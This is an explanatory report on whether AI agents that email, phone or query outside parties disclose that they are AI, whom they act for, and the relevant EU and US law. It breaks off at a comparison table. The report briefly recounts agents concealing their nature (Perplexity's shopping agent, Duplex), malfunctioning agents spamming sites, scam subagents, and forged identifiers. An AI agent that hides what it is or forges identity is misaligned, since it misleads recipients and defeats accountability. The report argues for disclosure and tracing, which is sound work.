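# Identity disclosure by AI agents that contact outside parties, and its limits as risk communication

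## Agents, recipients and what an agent can disclose about itself

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or computer code. Some of these steps involve people who never chose to deal with the agent, as when it emails or phones them, fills in their forms or queries their websites. Identity disclosure is a signal to these people, or to the software behind their websites, that the sender is an AI agent. It sometimes also identifies which agent it is and whose.

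Risk communication is broader than identity disclosure. It is a two-way exchange about what could cause harm, how likely and severe the harm is, and what people can do about it. For example, a river authority's staff communicate risk when they warn a town of a flood, explain how high the water may rise and answer residents' questions about when to leave.

### The parties, and one example

Suppose a client wants to know whether floods on a river have become more frequent. He gives the question to a research agent run by a software company. The agent finds a public dataset of river levels, repeatedly queries the dataset's website and finds a gap of several months in the records. It emails the woman who maintains the dataset to ask about the gap. She has never heard of the client, the company or the agent.

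The software company is the operator because it runs the agent and sends its requests. The client is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The maintainer and her website are both recipients. A recipient is any outside person, firm or website that an agent contacts. The email and the queries are outbound requests, meaning any message, call or web request that an agent sends to a person or system outside the operator.

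Researchers use other names for some of these roles. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses "deployer" for the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, and "user" for whoever gives the system instructions. The user and the principal are often the same person, but when an employee instructs an agent that works for her employer, she is the user and the employer is the principal. Someone who runs an open model on her own computer is both operator and principal, with no company between her and the people her agent contacts.

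Programs can be agents to different degrees, depending on their autonomy. Chan and colleagues look at how fully people have specified the system's behaviour in advance, how goal-directed it is, how directly it affects the world and how long it can pursue a goal. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, distinguish agents from older automation such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, whose possible actions an observer could mostly list in advance. A script that downloads the river data makes the same request every night, but the research agent chooses its next step as it goes, so neither the client nor the operator knew beforehand that it would write to the maintainer.

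Tang and Saadé distinguish the legal meaning of "agent" from the technical one. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for a principal, and the agent's actions may bind the principal. Calling software an agent does not give it that legal status. If the maintainer replies with licence terms and the software answers "agreed", that answer alone does not settle whether the client has agreed to anything.

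### Six things the maintainer might want to know

The maintainer opens the email. She could reasonably ask:

1. Is the sender human?
2. Which operator runs it?
3. For whom does it act?
4. What has its principal authorised it to do?
5. What does it intend, that is, what goal is it pursuing and what will it do next?
6. How likely is it to cause harm?

Identity disclosure gets as far as number 4 at most. A line such as "an AI assistant wrote this message" stops at number 1.

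Knowing that a sender is not human does not establish that it is an AI agent, because plenty of other software, such as a program that sends out a newsletter, is not human either. An identifier may show only that some agent took part, or it may point to a particular one. Chan and colleagues treat this choice as a basic part of the design. Identifying the particular agent makes it easier to report and investigate an incident.

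Even when an agent names its operator, it can be unclear what the name refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Engineers there discussed the difference between the identity of a piece of software and the identity of one running copy of it, which in her view the field has often blurred. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call such a copy an instance, with its own user, tools and history. Thousands of clients may use the same research agent, so the product's name will not help the maintainer much if she wants to complain about one of them. Identification is harder still if the agent starts a subagent to run the queries while it writes the email itself, because two instances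 have then contacted her about one job.

Websites currently know least about whom an agent acts for. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, describes the problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) as intermediaries hiding the user from the server. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* includes Cloudflare's example of a human assistant named Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. A bank notices that one of the four is guessing passwords. Because the bank deals only with Ezra, it can only ban her, and the other three clients lose their access too.

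An answer to this question need not be a name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", in which somebody authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to licence plates and vehicle registries, and stress that the link can stay private. Only authorised parties might see the identity, for instance when legal action requires it, or the recipient might learn just that a real person is responsible. The client in the example may have good reasons to prefer this, perhaps because he is about to buy a house by the river and does not want the seller to find out that he is worried about floods.

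Authority is separate from identity, as Flanagan rightly insists. A service that knows which software made a request still knows very little about whether to allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has authority to do something without learning who gave that authority. In the example, the client may have authorised the agent to read public data and ask questions, but not to accept licence terms or spend money. To show this, the operator would need to send some record of what the client authorised. Authority is on the list of things identity disclosure can cover only because engineers are working on ways to send such a record along with the agent's identity. The maintainer also need not accept everything the client authorises. If he authorises his agent to download the whole dataset, she still decides whether the website permits it.

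Intention is the first item on the list that goes beyond identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public for advice on many questions, including how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. One possible answer is what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which is extra information attached to an identifier and could include the goals the user has given the agent. That would help the maintainer somewhat, but a goal doesn't specify how the agent will pursue it. An agent asked to "find out whether floods have become more frequent" might send twelve queries to her website or twelve thousand, and it works out which as it goes along.

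Stating the goal also reduces the principal's privacy, because every recipient who learns an agent's purpose learns something about the person behind it. Flanagan contrasts a company that learns a traveller visited several airline websites with one that learns he told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets him to a job interview without his employer finding out.

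The remaining question is about harm. An agent card could include the results of safety tests on the underlying system and a list of earlier incidents. Chan and colleagues also propose certification, under which some body would make, verify and if necessary revoke claims about how an agent behaves. The maintainer would learn more from either than from a name, but both are records of conduct, and a recipient can have an agent's full identity without them. Test results are also limited because instances of the same system can have different tools and instructions, and so behave differently. The chance that this agent will overload this website also depends on how much traffic the server can take, which the maintainer knows and the operator does not. This is a practical reason why risk communication has to run in both directions. The report later checks each of the six answers against the evidence.

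### Disclosure that people read and disclosure that machines read

The research agent reached the maintainer by email and through web queries, and each route needs its own kind of disclosure. In the email, the natural form is a sentence she can read. In the web queries, it is a header, a short line of text sent with every request that server software reads but people rarely see.

Chan and colleagues treat an identifier's form and its audience as separate decisions. The form depends on what the agent produces. A watermark might suit an image, while a header suits a request to a website. The audience might be the other party to a transaction, the company that provides a service, or other agents.

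Neither form of disclosure can replace the other. If the operator labels only the web queries, the maintainer may answer the email believing that a student wrote it, unless she checks her server's logs. Labeling only the email leaves her website unable to distinguish the agent's queries from anyone else's, so it cannot count them or slow them down. The two forms also suit different content. A sentence is enough to tell a person that no human wrote the message. A cryptographic signature can help a server check which operator sent a request, but it would mean nothing to most people who saw it in an email.

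Sometimes an agent gives the recipient false information about itself rather than none. People commonly give agents their own passwords, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, warns that firms may then struggle to tell the agent from a human. Suppose the dataset's website requires an account and the client gives the agent his login. The server records the client's account, which is fairly good evidence of who is behind the request, but its records wrongly indicate that a human is at the keyboard.

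### The older meaning of "non-human identity"

The phrase "non-human identity" already has a different meaning in computer security, where it refers to the accounts and credentials that software uses to access other systems. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, gives service accounts, API keys and OAuth apps as examples. A service account is a login for a program instead of a person. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to use another program's service, and an OAuth app is an application that a user has let into an account without handing over the password. The list of risks that Skverer introduces comes from the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes widely used guidance on software security. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) gives more examples, including the keys and roles that give software access to servers and cloud systems.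 Security teams worry that organisations hold many such credentials with too little oversight.

Booth and colleagues write about AI agents in this older sense. They want an organisation's access systems to distinguish agents from humans, limit what each agent may do and log its actions. Their examples are agents that manage calendars, analyse security data or help deploy software inside an enterprise. They say the first stage of the project will not address external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. To the maintainer, the research agent is one of these external agents.

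Internal identity and disclosure to outsiders differ in who issues the identity and who reads it. Inside an organisation, the same people create the agent's credentials, check them and cancel them when something goes wrong. The maintainer who received the agent's email did not issue those credentials and cannot cancel them. Even if the operator has done everything properly, with a separate account for the agent, keys that expire within the hour and a log that ties each action to the client, she still has an unexplained email. Good internal identity makes disclosure easier, since an operator who cannot tell its own agents apart cannot tell her which one wrote, but it is not itself disclosure. When a policy document calls for "non-human identities" for agents, it is worth checking which of the two it means.

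### How much of the traffic is automated

Bots, meaning automated programs of every kind, made 57.5 percent of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Cloudflare data cited in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) again reported that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network was automated, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part.

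HWSW's *Cloudflare*, a Hungarian news report, gives the main caveats to Cloudflare's figure: only about a fifth of all websites use the company's network, and the percentage covers requests for HTML, the code of web pages, rather than all internet traffic. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist cited in the report, objects that Cloudflare's own public data still show mostly human traffic overall. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for controlling bots. However, the French technology group Thales arrived at a similar figure, 53 percent, for 2026.

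Most of this traffic does not come from agents like the one in the example. In *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, Shrivastava distinguishes crawlers, which scan websites to build search indexes or training data, fetchers, which look up a page to answer a user's question, and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Even within AI-driven traffic, training crawlers made up 67.5 percent according to the security firm HUMAN Security, a figure Osmonbekov also reports. Nobody has a firm number for agents alone. Detection systems pick up traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern, but they often miss agents that browse the way people do, so any count of agents depends partly on how many identify themselves.

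## Why agents are asked to identify themselves

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a virtual assistant that could phone a business and hold a realistic conversation about a simple matter such as an appointment. Duplex said "um" and "uh", which Google called part of "sounding natural" and critics called impersonation. Duplex is the main example in *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), a paper by seven Stanford researchers, published by the university's institute for human-centred AI. By then Duplex was available in 49 US states, and the paper cites tests reported by The Verge in which Duplex routinely fooled people.

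Under the proposed rule, an autonomous AI would have to identify itself as an AI whenever a person or another program asks. It would answer with a cryptographic token that also names the product. If the AI learns from its surroundings, the token would include a fingerprint of the AI's ownership and training history.

There are four main arguments for making agents identify themselves, and they call for quite different amounts of disclosure.

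### People should not be misled about whether they are dealing with a human

1. People speak and act differently depending on whether they think they are dealing with a human.
2. An agent that talks or writes as people do will lead many of them to think that they are, unless somebody tells them otherwise.
3. It wrongs a person to leave her with a false belief that shapes what she does, when correcting it would cost almost nothing.
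4. So whoever runs the agent should make sure people know that it is not human.

Stanford HAI illustrates the first step with a phone call from a debt collector who knows everything about the debtor's finances and shows no sympathy. The debtor pleads frantically, but the caller only repeats a menu of repayment options. If the debtor knew he was talking to a bot with fixed options, he might stop pleading and be less angry. For the second step, the researchers cite work suggesting that people without special training could not distinguish text by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, from human writing.

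The third step is the most open to dispute. A restaurant that takes a booking from Duplex gets the booking whether or not it knows the caller is an AI, so the false belief does little harm. Disclosure can also do harm. The Stanford researchers ask, without answering, whether an AI crisis counsellor might rightly conceal what it is if its help depended on the caller thinking it human. This exception would be narrow, because the deception would have to benefit the person deceived. It would not cover the agent that emails the maintainer about river data, because if she takes it for a student and spends an hour on a kind and careful answer, the benefit goes to the client.

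This argument applies to messages and calls but not to the agent's web queries, since a server has no beliefs about who is contacting it. It also requires very little disclosure, since the statement "an AI assistant wrote this" fully satisfies it.

### On request or at first contact

Stanford HAI's shibboleth rule requires an agent to identify itself only when asked, so it protects people who are already suspicious. The people most thoroughly fooled will not think to ask, and Stanford HAI itself notes that bots are probably harder to detect when nobody has told people to look for one. Asking is also awkward. On the phone, the question may insult a human caller. By email, the maintainer would have to write back and wait for an answer, after she had already given the message the attention she wanted to save.

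Disclosure at first contact avoids this, but it adds a sentence to every call, including the many in which the recipient doesn't mind that the caller is an AI. It also lets the recipient hang up before the agent has explained why it is calling. The Stanford researchers leave open whether some agents should identify themselves without being asked.

If the wrong lies in the false belief that the caller is human, disclosure at first contact is better than disclosure on request, because the belief forms in the opening seconds of a call. A duty to answer truthfully when asked is still useful afterwards, since an employee may miss the opening notice or pass the phone to a colleague who never heard it. Between machines the timing hardly matters, because a server can query every visitor automatically. The statutes in the next section differ on when disclosure is due.

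### Recipients need someone answerable

1. When an agent causes a loss or breaks a promise, the recipient needs a person or company that must answer for it.
2. The agent cannot be that party.
3. The recipient often cannot discover from the message or request who is.
4. So an agent's messages should lead back to its operator or its principal.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains that an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability does not deter it. Air Canada nevertheless tried to shift responsibility to its software. In 2022 a chatbot on its website wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument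 in 2024.

The customer knew whose website he was on, but the maintainer in the river example has only an email, and learning that an AI wrote it does not help her find whoever is responsible. This argument therefore applies only if the disclosure includes a name or some other way to reach the responsible party.

Several parties may share the blame when an agent causes harm. Cheong and colleagues list the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built the agent, the suppliers of its tools, and the user. Without internal logs, an outsider can rarely show which of them caused the harm. Naming the operator won't settle that question, but the maintainer doesn't need an answer before she complains, only one party that has to reply.

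### What agency law says about hidden principals

The law of agency has long dealt with go-betweens who conceal whom they work for. Suppose the client authorises a human assistant to buy a licence to the river data. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) sets out the American rules, under which who is party to the contract depends on what the maintainer knows about the client.

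| What the maintainer knows | Legal term for the principal | Whom the contract binds, besides her |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is buying for the client, whom she can identify | Disclosed | The client |
| The assistant is buying for somebody, but she does not know whom | Unidentified, or partly disclosed | The client and the assistant |
| Nothing; she thinks the assistant is buying for himself | Undisclosed | The client and the assistant |

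The difference exists because she cannot judge whether a stranger will pay. If she does not know who the client is, or that he exists, the law lets her claim payment from the assistant. The assistant has a strong incentive to name the client, since doing so avoids this liability, but agency law does not require it.

The rules fit badly when the research agent replaces the assistant. Making the agent a party to the contract gives the maintainer nobody to collect from. Desai and Riedl argue that AI agents are tools, not agents in the legal sense, because software can't consent to the relationship or fear the penalties that keep human agents in line. The doctrine also concerns who the principal is, not whether the go-between is an AI. An email that names the client discloses the principal even if it doesn't mention that software wrote it, while an email from "an AI assistant" with no other details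 leaves the principal unidentified.

This is partly why Desai and Riedl call it an open question whether a third party needs to know that an AI agent is acting. Agency law does not require this disclosure, and online commerce has its own ways to check authority and ability to pay. In one of their examples, a historian forgets to give her agent a price limit and it tries to buy her a rare book for $24 million, but her card company declines the payment. A seller might still want to know when a buyer is an agent, to see whether agents cause more returns and disputed payments, but Desai and Riedl regard that as a matter of product quality and efficiency. If an agent harms the seller, they would apply product liability law.

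They still favour disclosure because it would address fears about secret actions, and would let a business judge what it is dealing with and refuse if it prefers. They propose training agents to disclose that they are acting for a user, in addition to the usual aims of being helpful, honest and harmless.

Their confidence in existing checks is reasonable for purchases, which a card company can check. It is much less convincing for the maintainer's inbox, where the agent takes up her time and only she can decide whether to give it.

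### Recipients bear costs that they need to manage

1. Every email takes up somebody's attention, and every web request uses some of a server's capacity.
2. Agents can send far more of both than their principals could by hand, at little cost to the principals.
3. Recipients are entitled to decide how to spend their own attention and capacity.
4. To decide sensibly, they need to distinguish agents' requests from people's.

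The case for identification is weaker for servers, because a maintainer can limit every visitor to a hundred queries an hour without knowing what any of them is. Social media companies already cap how often programs may query their services, as Desai and Riedl point out. A label becomes useful when the maintainer wants a separate limit for agents, or needs to add up the queries that one agent spreads over many addresses.

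Limits on the number of messages don't protect a recipient's attention well, because a single email can take an hour to answer. A long, careful question from a person usually means they put work into it, and recipients often take that work as a sign that the answer matters to the sender. An agent can produce the same email in seconds. A recipient who knows that an agent wrote it can still reply, perhaps with a link to the documentation instead of an hour's work.

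Both uses of a label depend on honest senders. Desai and Riedl expect bad actors to ignore a disclosure requirement, as they do the rules on spam. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest that services could give operators a reason to comply by slowing down agents that lack an identifier while still letting them in. Some businesses have gone to court instead. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent had used Amazon's site while concealing that it was an agent. Desai and Riedl say that, whichever side eventually wins, the dispute shows that site owners want to know when agents visit.

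### Incident responders need to trace an agent and stop it

1. An agent that malfunctions, or that somebody misuses, can move from one service to the next.
2. Each service can block the agent from its own systems, but stopping it altogether usually takes its operator or user.
3. To reach them, and to show that several incidents involve the same agent, responders need an identifier that stays the same across services.
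4. So agents should carry such an identifier.

Chan and colleagues test the idea on two invented cases. In one, a user leaves an agent running to recommend media and shopping. The agent malfunctions without his noticing and begins to spam forums and overload websites. The sites could cancel its access keys or block its internet address, but it would continue elsewhere. If the agent carries an identifier, each site can report it to the operator, who sees several complaints about the same agent, investigates and shuts it down. Chan and colleagues admit that they do not know how much damage such an agent would do, and that the operator might ignore the reports.

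Chan and colleagues' other case is a scam in which a user's agent starts several subagents, some through different operators, to phone victims through a telephone service. The service records each subagent's identifier with the call, and a link to the agent that started it. After victims complain, the police follow these links to the original agent and its user, getting a warrant for the operators' logs if necessary. The police could also trace the calls through internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that identifiers would save time. A scammer could avoid the scheme by running his own agents or choosing an operator that issues no identifiers, but the telephone service could then refuse to connect agents without identifiers.

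A forged identifier is worse than none because it can implicate an innocent user. An attacker's agent could present another agent's identifier while sending spam or attacking a website, and the other agent's user would be blamed and might be unable to prove that the system was at fault. Chan and colleagues advise investigators never to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence. Responders need an identifier that they can verify and that points to one running copy of the agent, not just to the product, so a line in an email or an unverified name in a web request is not enough.

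### Objections of principle

People do not normally announce their tools. Someone who writes to the maintainer using a translation program doesn't have to tell her, and neither does someone whose browser fills in a form. On this view, an agent is a more capable browser, the client is the one making contact, and a duty to disclose would let every website decide which software its visitors may use.

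Cheong and colleagues base their reply on how much the user delegates. A user of ordinary software specifies each operation, while a user of an agent specifies the goal and the software chooses the means. Those means include sending emails, placing holds and confirming bookings, which other people then rely on. The agent, not the client, decided to write to the maintainer. The objection does hold for a program that only presses the buttons its user names. Desai and Riedl call agents tools and still favour disclosure. The word "tool" helps to show that a human or a company is responsible for what an agent does, but the recipient may still have good reason to know that an agent is involved.

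Privacy is a more serious worry. An agent's stated goal can reveal something about its user. Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that agents may also be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few operators, whom governments could pressure. *IDs for AI Systems* describes how an identifier could harm privacy even if it contains no name. Websites could recognise the identifier on each visit, as they do with cookies, and gradually learn the user's habits. Thieves could steal the operator's list of which user has which identifier. Advertisers or political campaigns could then target one person's agent with messages.

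This objection applies much more strongly to some kinds of disclosure than to others. A statement that the sender is an AI reveals almost nothing about the client. The operator can give the maintainer someone to hold accountable by naming itself, while keeping the client's name private. Chan and colleagues think that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, for instance when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure. Technical methods, explained in a later section, can reduce the exposure further. But the operator's list still exists, and people who run their own agents reveal their own identity when they name the operator.

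Disclosure may also harm people who depend on agents. A man who cannot see well enough to use a booking website might send an agent to do it. If the site blocks every agent that identifies itself, it shuts him out too, although its owner may never have thought about people like him. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that services might use information about users to predict fraud and so unfairly refuse whole groups. Desai and Riedl, however, count refusal as a benefit, and want restaurants to be able to reject agents just as some choose not to take online reservations.

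Defenders of disclosure can answer that concealment protects this man poorly, since a site that detects his agent may block it anyway. They can add that an identifier could help him get access. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents with identifiers might skip the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. They would still admit agents without identifiers, and would limit any requirement to settings such as large payments and contact with humans. These safeguards are sensible, but a duty to disclose does not create them. The objection stands until someone restricts what recipients may do with the information. A later section discusses how often websites block agents that identify themselves.

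Finally, much work is partly human and partly automated. Stanford HAI foresaw customer service staff typing a few words and letting a model turn them into fluent prose. It also raised the possibility that human callers might pose as bots to escape blame. In the river example, the agent might draft the email and the client might change two sentences before sending it, so neither "human" nor "AI" would describe the result well.

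Some cases are still easy, and the Stanford researchers considered Duplex one of them. In mixed cases, a sensible label depends on why the recipient wants to know. If she is worried about deception, she needs to know whether a human has read the message and will read her reply. If she wants someone to hold responsible, the client's name is enough, whoever chose the words. If she is concerned about server load, she needs to know whether software sets the pace of the requests. "Drafted by an AI and checked by a person" could be an honest label for the client's email, provided that he really checks it and doesn't just approve forty drafts in a minute.

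## What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer AI agents in the European Union have had to design them so that the people concerned learn that they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty comes from Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, applies to providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies.

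The EU AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. It defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. An AI agent meets that definition, and the European Commission takes the same view in a statement that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give the fullest account of how the article applies to agents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission also goes further than the article's wording on one important point about agents.

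### Who has the duty

A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name or trademark. The software company in the river example is the provider if it sells the research agent under its own name, and if it places the agent on the EU market, its location doesn't matter. A company that stays out of that market can still have the duty when people in the EU use its system's output, but the European Commission makes an allowance for use that is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. An American company with only American clients might try to rely on this allowance when its agent emails a maintainer in Vienna, but the argument would not be very convincing, because a company whose product writes to strangers should expect some of them to be in the EU.

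A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The client is not a deployer if he is choosing a house for himself, but if he works for an insurer that wants the flood data, the insurer is a deployer. This distinction does not affect the duty in Article 50(1), which applies only to the provider. Deployers have other duties under Article 50, such as labelling deepfakes.

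The duty also covers open-source agents, but it does not apply to a developer who releases only a component, such as a model or a tool. If the client assembles his own agent from free components and runs it at home, it is unclear who the provider is. The definition includes individuals who put a system into service under their own name, but it is not obvious that this covers someone running a program on his own laptop.

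### The four criteria, applied to the email and the queries

According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) applies to a system only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply that follows fixed rules is not.
2. Its provider intends it to interact with people, so that each side can respond to the other.
3. It interacts with them directly, without a human in between who passes on what it produces.
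4. The other party is a human being, whether a consumer or a professional.

The research agent's email to the maintainer meets all four conditions. The maintainer did not start the exchange, but under the guidelines an AI system may start it, and one message with one reply is enough. The Commission names email as a possible channel and lists managing correspondence among the tasks that bring agents under the duty.

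The second condition leaves a gap for agents that only send announcements and cannot read the replies. The provider of such an agent could argue that it had no duty because there was no two-way exchange, although the people who received the announcements would be just as mistaken about who wrote them.

The third condition decides many cases in which a human and an agent share the work. If the client properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it himself, he is the one corresponding with the maintainer, and Article 50(1) does not apply. It is not enough that a human could step in, so the provider still has the duty if the client approves drafts without reading them.

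The agent's queries to the dataset's website fail the fourth condition. The Commission excludes calls between machines whose outputs are not intended to reach a person, and a server answers these queries without the maintainer seeing them. The exclusion depends on who will read the content, whatever technology carries it. If the agent typed its question into the site's contact form, it would also send a web request, but the maintainer would read the question and might answer it, so the duty should apply as it does to the email.

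### The agent's nature and its principal

Under the guidelines, providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The European Commission says the second disclosure is needed to make clear who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. The agent must make both disclosures to third parties, such as the maintainer, as well as to the client who gave the instructions.

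A provider often cannot predict whom its agent will contact, as in the river example. The Commission says the provider should then build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including a person who represents a company. The agent should also remind the client that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

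The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that the agent is artificial. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and does not mention anyone the system acts for. Even the Commission's guidelines, in their general description of the notice for interactive systems, mention only the system's artificial, non-human nature. A provider that labels its agent's emails as AI but leaves out the client would be ignoring the Commission's advice, but could still argue in court that it had complied with the article.

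The Commission also does not explain how precisely the agent must identify the principal. If the agent writes "I am an AI agent writing for a private client", the maintainer learns that somebody is behind the message, but not whom to hold responsible. Giving the client's full name would identify him, but would also reveal to a stranger that he is asking about floods. The agent paragraph makes no exception for private individuals with good reason to stay anonymous, and it does not mention the more private option of naming the operator instead.

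### When the AI is obvious

The provider need not inform people if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. This standard comes from the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. The provider must work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then what an average member of that group would notice. If the group is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less of them.

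The European Commission wants this exception to apply only where there is "almost no doubt left". Its examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A helpdesk chatbot on a website does not qualify, because customers may think a person is answering. The exception also does not apply merely because people know in general that chatbots and agents exist.

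The exception for cases where the AI is obvious will rarely apply to an agent that contacts strangers. A maintainer who works with data may recognise the style of a language model, but the same agent might then write to a retired volunteer who reads a river gauge. The provider does not control who receives the messages, so it cannot easily show that the AI would be obvious to all of them. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, such as an AI undercover agent.

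### Timing and form

The EU requires that people receive the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction with the system. "First" applies to each person separately. If an agent phones the maintainer's office and she hands the phone to a colleague, the agent must give the notice again, because this is the colleague's first interaction. One prominent notice per person is usually enough, although the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial or health advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

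Providers can choose the form. The Commission's examples include an AI label at the top of an agent's email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. It rejects several others if a provider uses them alone:

- a notice in the terms and conditions
- a mark that only software can read
- a distinctive tone on the phone
- a vague word such as "assistant"

An agent that signed its email "Research Assistant" would therefore fall short. As far as feasible, the Commission would also like agents to prove their identity in a way recipients can check. It mentions the EU's digital identity wallets, which can hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and authority.

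### Fines and complaints

A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a small company with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the office is also responsible when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the software company built its research agent on another company's model, a national authority would normally handle the case.

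Anyone, including the maintainer, may complain to an authority. She would have trouble doing so if the agent disclosed nothing, because she might only suspect that software wrote the email and would not know which company to complain about. The client could complain much more easily because he knows which agent he used, but the missing label did not mislead him.

### Whether agents' web requests need a label

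Article 50(2) separately requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a form that software can read. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (Chan, 2025), a policy brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this requirement probably covers agents' web requests and browser actions such as clicks.

His argument starts from the word "outputs". Article 50(2) applies to most agents because they generate text, and it requires marks on "the outputs of the AI system". The Act's examples of outputs include "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". Online purchases and requests that make a server send back data are both such decisions. The list of examples is also not complete, since "such as" introduces it. Agents often represent their actions as text too, and the article expressly covers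 text.

Chan recognizes that this could cover too much. A language model also produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and marking these would not be useful because most users never see them. He therefore argues that marking actions would be useful, because people may mistake an agent's likes and shares on social media for the opinions of real people, and feasible, because a provider could add a line such as "AI_generated: True" to each web request. Because the article requires the marking to be robust and reliable, he also wants recipients to be able to check who created the label and whether anyone has changed it.

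Under the European Commission's final guidelines, if an agent's action produces text, images, audio or video that people can perceive, the provider must mark that content. Web requests and browser actions that nobody is meant to perceive directly do not need a mark, and neither do intermediate steps such as the agent's reasoning. The Commission reasons that Article 50(2) exists to help people distinguish synthetic content from other content.

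This is persuasive for the river queries, because nobody will mistake a request for last March's water levels for a human opinion. It is less persuasive for Chan's example of an agent liking a post. Nobody sees the click, but thousands of people may see the total and draw conclusions from it. The guidelines appear not to require a mark on the click, even though it could mislead people in the way that the article is meant to prevent. The article's wording also gives Chan some support, because it refers to the system's outputs and not only to its content. A court could still side with him, but for now a provider that follows the guidelines has no reason under Article 50 to label its agent's queries.

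The two duties apply to the example as follows, on the Commission's reading:

| What happens | Must people be told, under Article 50(1)? | Must the provider add a machine-readable mark, under Article 50(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the maintainer | Yes | Yes, to the text |
| The agent types a question into a contact form that she reads | Yes | Yes, to the text |
| The agent queries the dataset's website | No | No |
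| The agent reasons about which query to send next | No | No |
| The client properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it himself | No | Yes, to the draft |

Chan admits that a label on a web request would be extremely easy to remove, since the request would still work with that one line deleted. He expects labels to work mainly if recipients start refusing requests without them. He also doubts that the label "AI-generated" will remain informative as such content becomes common, and thinks people will need to know which AI system they are dealing with, or whose. Article 50 does not require web requests or content to include this information.

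### What the Code of Practice leaves out

Chan hoped that a planned code of practice would settle the question of web requests. The European Commission published its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026. One section covers how providers mark audio, images, video and text under Article 50(2), and the other covers how deployers label deepfakes and certain published texts under Article 50(4).

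The code does not cover Article 50(1). A company that signs it gets a simpler way to show regulators that it marks its agent's text correctly, but not that the agent properly informed the maintainer. The European Commission confirms that providers decide for themselves how to meet the duty to inform people, taking the guidelines into account. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply with the marking rules, but the duty to inform people has no such grace period.

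### California's bot law and the attempt to widen it

California has had a law on undeclared bots since July 2019. Its legislature later considered a broader one, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a federal bill on agents, the AI AGENT Act, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine has analysed. The measures compare with the EU's duty as follows:

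| Measure | Who must act | What triggers it | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1), EU | The agent's provider | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
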